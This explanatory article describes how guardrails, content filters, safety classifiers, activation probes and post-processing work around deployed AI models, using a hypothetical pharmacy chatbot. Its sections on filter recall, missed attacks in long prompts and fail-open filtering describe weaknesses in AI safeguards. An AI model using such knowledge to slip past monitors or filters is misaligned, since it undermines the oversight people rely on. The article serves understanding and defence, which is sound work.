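# Guardrails, content filters and post-processing in deployed AI systems: how they work, how they change risk, and how to record them

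## What are guardrails, content filters and post-processing?

A guardrail is any check or change applied to an AI assistant's input or output by something other than its main model. The main model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. When people use an assistant through an app or website, there is almost always other software between them and the model. Some of it reads the user's message before the model does, and some blocks or rewrites the answer before it reaches the screen.

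A content filter is a guardrail that sorts text, images or audio into allowed and not allowed. The simplest filters are lists of forbidden words. A safety classifier is a filter that is a trained model and outputs a score or a verdict. If it outputs a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which content is not allowed. Post-processing is any change to an answer after the model has produced it. Filtering and post-processing overlap slightly, since an output filter that replaces a bad answer with a stock apology both sorts the answer and changes it.

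Companies that sell these components tend to use "guardrail" to mean a set of them. Microsoft, for example, uses it for a named collection of controls, each of which specifies a risk to detect, the points at which to check for it and what to do if it is found. A firm that reports having "a guardrail" may therefore have anything from a single word list to a dozen classifiers.

### The path of a message

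Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chain pays a cloud host for access to a model built by a separate company, the model developer. The chatbot answers questions about opening hours, orders and over-the-counter medicines, and it is supposed to pass questions about a customer's own treatment to a pharmacist. Its input filter and output filter are safety classifiers that the host supplies and maintains, but the chain chooses their thresholds. After these filters, a redaction step, which is a short program written by the chain's staff, removes names, telephone numbers and prescription numbers from answers. A customer, Anna Reed, gives her name and prescription number and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets.

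Account checks run before anything reads the question. They use the sender's identity and history, and can block the sender or apply stricter settings. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model with strong hacking abilities that refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. In the pharmacy's case, Anna has an account with the chain, and the chain has an account with the host. The host knows only the chain's account, so the chain is responsible for blocking individual abusive customers.

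Next, the input filter receives Anna's text and can pass it on, flag it or block it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that Amazon's cloud service checks the message against all the configured policies in parallel, to save time. If the message violates any policy, the sender gets a reply that the business wrote in advance, and the business pays for the check but not for the model. Some operators instead use a fallback, which means sending the flagged request to a less capable model. Anna's question is harmless and ought to pass, but a filter for drug misuse might block it if the chain has set the threshold too low. The share of acceptable content that a filter blocks by mistake is its false positive rate.

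The chain's software then places the system prompt before Anna's message. The system prompt is a page of standing instructions in which the chain has set out what the chatbot is for, what tone to take and when to bring in a pharmacist. The model receives it along with the question, but the prompt doesn't block anything. The model runs on the host's machines and behaves as the developer trained it to. It can answer, answer in part or decline. Here it drafts a reply that greets Anna by name, repeats her prescription number and tells her to speak to a pharmacist before combining the two medicines.

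If the chatbot could also look things up in the chain's stock database, its exchanges with the database could be checked too. Microsoft offers two further inspection points for agents, which are assistants that use other software. One covers the request the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the other covers the content the tool returns.

The output filter can let the draft through, block it or replace it with other text. It may catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, which no input filter could predict. But it catches only what its makers built it to detect, so a classifier for violence and hate speech will not flag a wrong dose of ibuprofen. The redaction step then replaces Anna's name and number with tags, and she sees the result.

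Finally, the system logs the exchange, and people or slower, more capable models may review it later. These reviewers cannot retract an answer that has already been sent, but they can suspend an account or ask for a change to the filters. For its image generator, OpenAI combines automated detection of biological misuse with human review and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of such misuse, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

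The path can differ between surfaces, which are the routes by which people reach a model, such as a consumer app, a coding tool or a programming interface (API). For example, a monitor checks OpenAI's Astra for unauthorised actions. When it pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

### Inside and outside the weights

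When a model itself declines a request, it does so because its developer trained it to, by rewarding refusals or giving it examples of them. This trained refusal is stored in the model's weights with everything else it has learned. To find out what a model can do without it, developers test a helpful-only model, a version trained or set up not to refuse.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show unusually clearly how much the model's weights and the filters each contribute to preventing forbidden images. The company wrote prompts meant to elicit such images and ran them through two modes of the product. An automated grader then decided which of the resulting images broke the rules, based on the consensus of ten judgements.

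| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the filters | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by the filters | 27 | 58 |
| Safe outcomes overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The third row gives the filters' recall, the share of the content they should block that they do block. The last row is similar for both modes, but the model produced forbidden images less than a third as often in thinking mode as in instant mode. OpenAI attributes this to training that teaches the model to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture. The filters therefore have much more to block in instant mode, and without them users would receive more forbidden images in that mode. The images that got past the filters are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains once the guardrails are in place.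 Because the test prompts were hostile, the results are weak evidence of how often such images appear in ordinary use.

Changing a trained refusal takes more training, then new tests and a new release of the model. The tests matter because even light retraining can change a model's behaviour considerably, as Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. A filter's threshold is a number in the settings, and changing it leaves the model's weights as they were. In IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, the threshold is a slider between 0 and 1. A low value blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, and a value of 1 turns the filter off. An operator can move the slider quickly, though finding out whether the new value is a good one takes longer. Replacing a safety classifier requires training the new classifier, but not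 the main model.

A business that rents a model usually cannot change its weights, but it can set thresholds and word lists within the host's limits. Microsoft, for instance, lets only approved customers turn off the filters on models that it sells directly. The host can also change the filters. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters and recommends that customers keep testing. The pharmacy's input filter might behave differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday, even if nobody at the chain had changed it. The configuration, meaning the full set of guardrails around a model, therefore has to include their versions as well as their thresholds, actions and exemptions.

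*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical repair to a chatbot much like the pharmacy's. The chatbot, called "AI Health Assistant", has begun to give plausible but dangerous medical advice. Without retraining any model, the engineers reword the instructions of a separate model that checks medical queries, and they tell the chatbot in its system prompt to defer to a human professional.

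The checking model in that repair is a guardrail by any definition, but the system prompt is a borderline case. Although operators can edit it as quickly as a filter setting, it works only to the extent that the main model follows it, which the model learns to do in training. Sun and colleagues place it outside the model because it contains no trained parameters, though they grant that it can be a core component of the system. The prompt can certainly change what an assistant does. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that routinely produced sexually explicit text, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's model, which they had not altered, and argued that explicit language was an inherent capacity of that model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at the developers'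 changes to the system prompt, their safety settings and the design of the app.

A safety classifier has trained weights, so it is unclear whether it counts as part of the model or only as part of the system. Sun and colleagues say at one point that a filter with trained parameters may count as part of the model, but elsewhere they class filters and guardrails as part of the system. Both statements can be true if the classifier is a second model inside the same system. Their own rule favours this reading. Under that rule, trained parts form one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot be used for it alone.

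An activation probe is a borderline case under the rule. It is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal numerical state instead of its text, so it cannot work without the main model. OpenAI reports adding classifiers of this sort to its defences against the use of GPT-5.6 for hacking. In practice a probe belongs with the filters, because its developer can retrain it or move its threshold without changing the main model. But only a party with access to the model's internals can run one, so the pharmacy cannot.

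### Changes to a finished answer

Redacting personal data is the simplest kind of post-processing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a masking option that replaces each personal detail with a tag such as {NAME} or {EMAIL} and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. IBM's filter is blunter and replaces whatever it flags in a model's output with the words "Potentially harmful text removed".

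Other steps add something to the output. The pharmacy could use a simple rule that adds a line to every answer naming a medicine, advising customers to consult a pharmacist. OpenAI adds two marks of origin to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0: metadata in C2PA, an industry format that records where a file came from, and an invisible watermark in the image. These marks help people who later come across a picture establish that an OpenAI product made it, but they do not prevent harmful pictures.

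Other checks lead to a change only when an answer fails them. If another program has to read the answer, a format check can confirm that every field is present and send the answer back if one is missing. A source check looks for claims in the answer that are not supported by the documents given to the model. IBM and Microsoft both list this as "groundedness".

Any of these steps can make the text the user saw differ from the text the model wrote. If the pharmacy logs only the redacted version, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model had repeated Anna's prescription number or somebody else's. If it logs the original, the log contains the personal data that the redaction was meant to remove.

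### From model cards to system cards

Much of the confusion about what an assistant will or will not do comes from using the word "model" for both the trained program and the product around it. Sun and colleagues define an AI model as trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and an AI system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines a system similarly and gives content filters as one of its two examples of such components. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises near-identical wording elsewhere for leaving out users and everything else that is not technology. This criticism has some force for the pharmacy, where the pharmacist who takes over the difficult questions does a good deal to keep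 the chatbot safe but would not appear on a list of software.

Documentation began with individual models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model should come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, its test data and its performance for different groups of people. One of the paper's two worked examples was a detector of toxic comments, which is a content filter, and its template includes an entry for decision thresholds. A model card can describe a filter on its own, but it has no natural place to record which filter is placed in front of which model, or what happens when the filter flags something.

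In February 2022, Meta piloted a "system card" for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed, because a model's own card would not show how a particular system uses the model. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of image classifiers, which all predict what is in a picture. One system may use the prediction to flag harmful posts, and another to recommend posts that people will like. The accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), proposed an overview of a system's components and how they interact.

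Developers of large language models adopted the name "system card" soon afterwards. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-3 in 2020 and a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic switched from model cards to system cards between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. A system card in this sense is a developer's published report on a model or system, its tests and its safeguards. The title doesn't reliably indicate what the document covers. Sun and colleagues observe that Google's document for Gemini 3 Pro is still called a "model card" but covers product-level safety filtering. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that most system cards concentrate on the model and omit the surrounding components and their access controls and logging. Their employer, the software company Red Hat, has published a system card for its customer chatbot, Ask Red Hat, that describes the chatbot's components and data sources.

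Few deployments as small as the pharmacy's are likely to have anything like this. The developer's system card would give the model's results in the developer's tests, perhaps with the developer's own filters in place. The host's manual would describe what the host's classifiers look for. Neither document could include the thresholds the chain chose, the wording of its system prompt or the fact that it uses a redaction program. Those facts would be documented only if the chain had written a guardrail record for each check, describing what the check examines, how it is set, what it does, how well it works and when it last changed.

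## How does a filter decide what to block?

Some filters search the text for listed words, and others score it with a trained classifier. A filter can also be a language model that applies a written policy, or a probe that reads the main model's internal state. These four mechanisms differ by factors of thousands in the compute they need and make different mistakes, so the large developers combine them.

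Suppose the pharmacy chain now wants a filter that catches questions about a customer's own treatment. So far, the chatbot has only an instruction in its system prompt to pass these questions to a pharmacist.

### Word lists and patterns

The chain could start with a list of phrases such as "my tablets" and "my prescription". A program searches each message for them and reports whether any appear. A program can also search for a pattern, or regular expression, which describes the form of a text instead of its exact wording, such as two letters followed by seven digits. The chain's redaction program finds prescription numbers this way. Such searches take almost no computing power, and anyone who reads the list can see why a message matched.

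Word lists fail because they ignore meaning. A list containing "my tablets" catches "When will my tablets arrive?", which the chatbot should answer, but misses Anna's question about "my blood pressure tablets". *Guardrails*, a page in an online guide to software engineering with AI agents, points out that exact matching also misses slightly altered text. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends fixed rules for clear-cut cases but warns that they handle satire and coded language poorly.

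Even a simple check can have bugs. *Guardrails System*, a developer guide to the AI module for the website software Drupal, notes that the module's built-in pattern check did not search the model's answers until a fix in version 1.3.5.

### Trained classifiers

A safety classifier learns from examples instead of using a list. Most current ones are small language models. The classifier breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a long list of numbers that represents the whole text. A final layer multiplies those numbers by learned weights and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each category. For Anna's question, the host's classifier might return 0.01 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.41 for drug misuse. The drug misuse score would get the question blocked at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5.

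One way to choose a threshold is to pick the one with the lowest weighted sum of errors on a set of labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with hacking, does this. It gives a weight of 5 to the share of attacks missed, 50 to the share of ordinary traffic flagged by mistake, and 2 to the share of harmless security questions flagged. Suppose one threshold misses 5% of attacks and flags 2% of ordinary traffic, while a higher one misses 15% and flags 0.2%. Leaving the security questions aside, the sums are 5 × 5 + 50 × 2 = 125 and 5 × 15 + 50 × 0.2 = 85. The higher threshold is chosen because its sum is lower, although it misses three times as many attacks. The paper's reason for these weights is that real attacks are very rare, so almost every message the filter checks is harmless.

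In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set the threshold of most of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measure how many attacks each classifier stops.

Some classifiers give grades instead of numbers. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes severity levels for each category of harm, which customers set separately for prompts and answers. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Operators treat "controversial" as unsafe if they want a strict filter, or as safe if they want a loose one.

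The main weakness of an off-the-shelf classifier is its fixed policy. Qwen3Guard has nine categories, from violence to copyright violation. None covers medical advice, so Qwen3Guard cannot enforce the pharmacy's rule. Nvidia's toolkit NeMo Guardrails simplifies connecting classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard or Nvidia's own NemoGuard to an application, but it does not change what they detect.

A fixed policy also makes the classifiers hard to compare. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a filter catches most of the bad content and flags little else. Llama Guard 4 scored 98.0 on one set of prompts and 51.3 on another, ToxicChat. On the Aegis test set, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two test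 sets differed in how strict they were, so some of what these scores count as error is disagreement about policy.

### From a written policy to a trained classifier

A company that wants a classifier for its own rule has to turn the rule into examples. The Qwen team reports that it divided its policy into fine-grained topics, collected a few prompts for each and had language models write many more from lists of keywords. It paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to flag the word "make". Models trained to refuse rarely write harmful answers, so the team got those answers from base models, which have not had that training. Larger Qwen models then labelled the examples by vote, and their labels closely matched those on a small set that people had checked. With translations into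 15 more languages, the dataset came to 1.19 million examples.

A classifier's decisions depend on the balance of safe and unsafe examples in its training data as well as on their content. When the team doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier moved some borderline prompts from unsafe to safe. The training mix therefore acts like a second threshold, but the operator can't see or change it. The team used this effect to create its middle label, "controversial". It trained a stricter and a more lenient model on different mixes and applied the label wherever the two disagreed.

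Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company retrained a classifier already in use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and used Opus 5 as the fallback. The classifier's rules are in a document Anthropic calls a constitution, which separates content to safeguard from content to allow. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, and asked internal and external experts for comments. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked it.

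In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier caused about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic gives less evidence that it still catches what it should, reporting only that it "generally" triggers on harmful content and dual-use research. The classifier also still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, because Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary short of the dangerous content. Since this safety margin is a design decision, better training data alone would not remove it.

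When a classifier has to withstand deliberate evasion, developers can add attacks from testing to its training data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company built the training data for its hacking-detection classifiers by starting with a collection of harmful exchanges and altering them to resemble jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible.

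### Models that read the policy

A trained classifier learns the policy from examples, not from the policy's text, so changing the policy requires new examples and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative, a freely downloadable language model that reads a written policy along with the content to judge, then returns a verdict and its reasoning. Researchers often call a model in this role a judge.

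The pharmacy could write its rule down and have a working filter the same day. OpenAI's guide recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short borderline examples. "Which ibuprofen is cheapest?" could be an example of an allowed question, and Anna's question could be an example of one for the pharmacist. The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, and advises against words like "generally". Adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly. Operators who don't want to write their own policies can use published ones, such as the set for protecting teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

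This flexibility takes more computing power and time. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and needs a data-centre graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. It also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes time. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, and in some of its launches this kind of safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power.

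A judge is not necessarily more accurate than a filter that needs less compute. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a judge. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model an F1 score of 79.3 on ToxicChat. The Qwen team reports 82.8 for its 8-billion-parameter classifier in loose mode. The gap means little, because the two teams set up their tests differently and loose mode suits that dataset, but the much smaller Qwen model is at least competitive.

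A judge also has to apply the policy it receives. To test how well judges do this, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 conversations for *SafePyramid* and paired each with three policies of about 20 rules. The judge had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, typically about six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got the whole set right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when the policies included exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the researchers recast the policies in invented concepts. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%, respectively.

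Its results improved to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and organised the relevant context for it. Checking a 20-rule policy this way takes about 20 runs per conversation. A filter that only has to block or pass would do better than these figures suggest, because it can identify the wrong rule and still make the right decision. Zhang and colleagues did not test how well people do the task.

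Judges made mistakes by matching keywords without checking who had made a statement or whether the speaker was denying it, and by applying exceptions because of one suggestive phrase. If the pharmacy's policy made an exception for customers who only want to know what the leaflet says, that exception would need the most testing.

*LPG* (2026) tests more directly whether judges follow the policy. The researchers took content that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and ran the judge again. A judge that follows the policy should now call the content safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specially trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%, so its verdicts evidently depended a good deal on its training, regardless of the policy.

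Some newer judges are trained to address this problem. *ConsisGuard* (2026) uses a larger model to write a rationale for each training example, and discards the example if the rationale is poorly grounded in the policy or does not justify the verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses a second model to check that the reasoning addresses each policy separately and uses no outside criteria.

### Activation probes

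As the main model works through a text, it computes thousands of numbers for every token at each of its layers. A probe reads these numbers, the activations, which represent what the model has extracted from the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers find w and b by training on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless.

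Probes add little computation because the main model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

However, a probe fits the activations of one model, so a new model needs a new probe. Probes can also be worse than classifiers that read the text at telling harmful content from harmless content. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged harmless scientific questions more often than such classifiers did.

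Long inputs cause further problems. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly affects the average. A version that used the highest value of a running average missed under 2%, but it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. Their preferred design computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts, although they trained it only on shorter inputs. Training a probe on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

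### Two stages

A probe takes almost no compute, but a large classifier is better at telling harmful content from harmless content, so a developer can use the probe to select which exchanges to send to the classifier. In Fable 5.1's defence against hacking, a probe screens all traffic and flags exchanges related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block them.

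Because escalation is not refusal, the probe can flag generously. Cunningham and colleagues ran an earlier system of this kind on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one escalated exchange in 110. That system combines the two scores as follows:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

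Each z is a raw score before conversion to a probability, and a positive value means "probably harmful". If the probe gives 1.0 and the classifier gives −2.0, the combined score is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35. With a threshold of zero, the exchange passes even though the probe's score was positive. The probe's score is worth keeping at this stage because a probe and a classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do.

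To estimate how much compute this saves, suppose there are 1 million requests of equal length and the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request. The first stage can be a smaller language model that uses a third as much compute, or a probe that uses about one twenty-thousandth as much.

| Design | Cost of first stage | Cost of large classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier on everything | none | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
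| Small model, escalates 10% | 333,000 | 100,000 | 433,000 |
| Small model, escalates 2% | 333,000 | 20,000 | 353,000 |
| Probe, escalates 5.5% | 50 | 55,000 | 55,050 |
| Probe, escalates 2% | 50 | 20,000 | 20,050 |

A probe that escalates 2% of requests cuts the compute needed to a fiftieth. A small model cuts it only to about a third, however few requests it escalates, because it still has to run on every request.

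The rows for 10% and 5.5% use the escalation rates of two systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, and the table's results agree well with their measurements. They report that the small model used about 77% of the first system's compute, as in the table. Replacing it with a probe cut total compute about eightfold, compared with 7.9-fold in the table.

They also compare each system's compute use with that of their previous generation of filters, which ran one classifier on all inputs and a smaller one on all outputs. If the previous generation used 100 units of compute, a single classifier that read questions and answers together used 150, the system with a small model as its first stage used 27.8, and the one with a probe used 3.5. Part of the drop from 150 came from newer, more efficient classifier models. Anthropic's first published version of these classifiers, in 2025, added 23%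 to the compute needed to run the assistant itself. If the previous generation added about the same, the version with a probe adds less than 1%.

Kramár and colleagues at Google rely more on the probe, setting two thresholds on its score. The probe alone passes requests that score below the lower threshold and classifies those above the upper one as attacks. Only the uncertain requests in between go to a language model. This combination made fewer weighted errors than running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every request, at about a fiftieth of the cost. It did best when it sent 8% of requests to the language model. The margins of error are wide, though, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

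The first stage can be a small, fast classifier instead of a probe. OpenAI uses such classifiers to pick out content about biology and self-harm, which its policy-reading model then reviews. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline whose early stages run on ordinary processors and escalate only uncertain cases, those with scores inside a set band. The width of this band hardly affected accuracy on four of the five tasks. For toxic language, the developers had lowered the classifier's threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.15, and widening the band sent most of the text to the slowest stage. An operator who changes the threshold in such a system may also have to reset the band.

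In all these designs, the larger model never checks what the first stage lets through, so developers set the first stage for high recall and accept many false alarms.

### Filtering text as it appears

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still generating it. An output filter then has to judge unfinished text, hold text back until it has checked it, or let text through and retract it if necessary.

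Repeatedly running an ordinary classifier on unfinished text wastes computation. If it checks a 320-token answer after every 32 tokens and starts from the beginning each time, it processes 1,760 tokens in all. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by scoring each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier checks tokens in batches and stores its earlier computations. It also takes the user's question into account, since an answer can look harmless on its own.

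Training such a filter is difficult because labels usually apply to a whole answer, and two answers may open with the same harmless sentences before only one turns harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the filter would learn to give the shared opening about a one-half probability of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's current score for it, averaged over 16 tokens. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so the opening has little influence.

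The Qwen team instead looks for the token at which an answer turns unsafe. Several models continue the answer from each token, and the team marks the first token after which at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe, provided that a judge also finds the text up to that token unsafe on its own.

A streaming filter judges each answer many times, and a single false alarm can cut off a harmless answer. Comparisons of these filters, including the one in *NExT-Guard* (2026), count an answer as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point. To reduce false alarms, Qwen3Guard requires two suspicious tokens in a row, and Anthropic's probe uses a running average.

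Judging an answer before it is complete makes a filter somewhat less accurate. The streaming Qwen3Guard scores about two points lower than the version that reads the whole answer. For about 86% of the 813 answers in one test, the streaming version's first alarm fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as harmful. When the alarm comes later, the user may already have read that sentence.

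Holding text back until it has been filtered keeps users from seeing text that is later blocked, but it causes delay. In the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, developers suggest that content filtering may have stalled an answer, and they quote Microsoft's documentation. By default, Microsoft's system collects text in a buffer, filters it and releases it only if it passes. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter. *Content streaming*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, lists this option as adding no delay because it does not buffer the text. Users may then read text before it has been filtered, and the application has to remove a passage from the screen to retract it.

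Some checks need the complete text, such as one that confirms that every field of a form is present. In Drupal's AI module, developers can mark a guardrail as unable to handle streaming, and the module then skips it whenever an answer is streamed. Version 1.4 added a partial remedy for redaction. The module starts holding text back when it finds one pattern and stops when it finds another, and the guardrail checks the text between them before the user sees it. The pharmacy could hide prescription numbers this way. But if its redaction program needed the whole answer and the chain turned on streaming to make the chatbot feel faster, the module would skip the program and Anna would see her prescription number.

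## What happens when a filter fires, and who is told?

Someone has to decide what happens when a filter fires, and that setting is separate from the threshold. Microsoft, for example, lets customers set each control either to block content or to annotate it, which means letting it through with a note of what the filter found. If the pharmacy's input filter flags Anna's question about ibuprofen, she might see an apology, an answer from another model or the normal reply, depending on the action the chain chose.

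### From refusal to account suspension

| Action | What Anna sees | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer, or an error message | The request, the category and the refusal |
| Replace the text | A stock sentence instead of the answer | Both texts, if the chain keeps the original |
| Redact part of it | The answer, with tags in place of some details | The tagged text, or the original with the personal data in it |
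| Fall back | A less capable model's answer, with or without a notice | The model that answered, if the software records it |
| Add a warning | The whole answer and an extra line | The answer and the rule that added the line |
| Log silently | The normal answer | A flag, which somebody may or may not read |
| Restrict the account | Delays, or no answers even to harmless questions | The earlier flags that led to the restriction |
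| Pass to a person | A wait, or nothing unusual if the review comes later | The reviewer's decision |

Anna will notice a refusal, but she may not learn the reason. If the chain's software handles a blocked question as a connection error, she will see "Something went wrong" and send the same question again. A fallback is much harder to notice if the software doesn't tell her about it, because she still gets a fluent answer.

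OpenAI combines several of these actions in order of severity. If a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI may first hold back a streamed answer while it runs more checks, and no text appears if the answer fails them. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. An earlier version of this guidance described checks on whole accounts. If an account sent many risky requests about biology or hacking, OpenAI could temporarily check everything it sent, whatever the subject, and activity in Codex could slow down answers in ChatGPT.

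A business that uses OpenAI's API can lose access because of what its customers send. If its requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high-risk, it gets errors and a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation. To avoid this, the business can attach to each request a safety identifier, which is a code that stands for one end user. A pharmacy chain, for example, could send a scrambled customer number, and OpenAI could then block one abusive customer without knowing who it was. But OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to undo.

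OpenAI's rules for its hacking-related models are milder. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, the company suspends an individual user only after human review and warnings. The suspension lasts seven days, and customers can appeal before it ends. If an organisation does not use safety identifiers, the suspension may apply to the entire organisation.

### When the filter itself fails

Filters sometimes crash or take too long. A system fails open if it then carries on without the check, and fails closed if it stops.

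In documentation from 2024, Microsoft states that its service fails open, meaning that a request completes unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow. The response carries the ordinary success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error entry in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft lists checking for this entry as a best practice for developers. An application that doesn't check will show unfiltered answers as if they had passed.

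The better choice depends on what the filter is for. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives 200,000 questions a month, and the drug misuse filter times out on 1 in 1,000 and should block 1 in 500. If the system fails open, 200 questions go unchecked, of which on average 0.4 are harmful, and the main model may still refuse those. If it fails closed, it rejects all 200, nearly all of them ordinary questions. Failing open looks reasonable on these figures if timeouts happen at random. If very long messages slow the filter down and are also more likely to be harmful, the average will be higher than 0.4. In a complete filter outage, a system that fails open leaves every question unchecked until the filter is working again.

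The chain's redaction program is different because many draft answers contain a name or a prescription number, so a large share of its failures would expose personal data. It would be safer for the chatbot to send a stock reply whenever that program crashes.

Failing closed also makes sense for agents, whose actions may be irreversible. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each action before the agent carries it out, and to block the action if the review is unavailable.

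### Claude Fable 5

What happens after a flag can also depend on the product surface. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable's additional classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to distill the model by training another on its output. In section 1.5 of the system card, Anthropic describes what happens when one of these classifiers fires.

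In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request automatically falls back to the most recent Opus model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. The app tells the user which model received the request.

The Messages API blocks the request by default, and its response includes a reason and a category. Developers can write their own retry or opt in to an automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers.

Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, and nobody can change that setting. Each time, they emit a session event that other software can read.

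Only the first of these arrangements guarantees that the person asking finds out. If a company builds an app on the API, Anthropic informs the company's software, and the company decides what to tell its users.

The rules have become more detailed since June. Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, lists Opus 5 as the fallback for requests about biology, chemistry or frontier AI development, and the older Opus 4.8 for requests about offensive hacking techniques.

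Anthropic now blocks requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback. Written-out reasoning is useful for distillation. At launch, distillation requests also went to Opus 4.8, according to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

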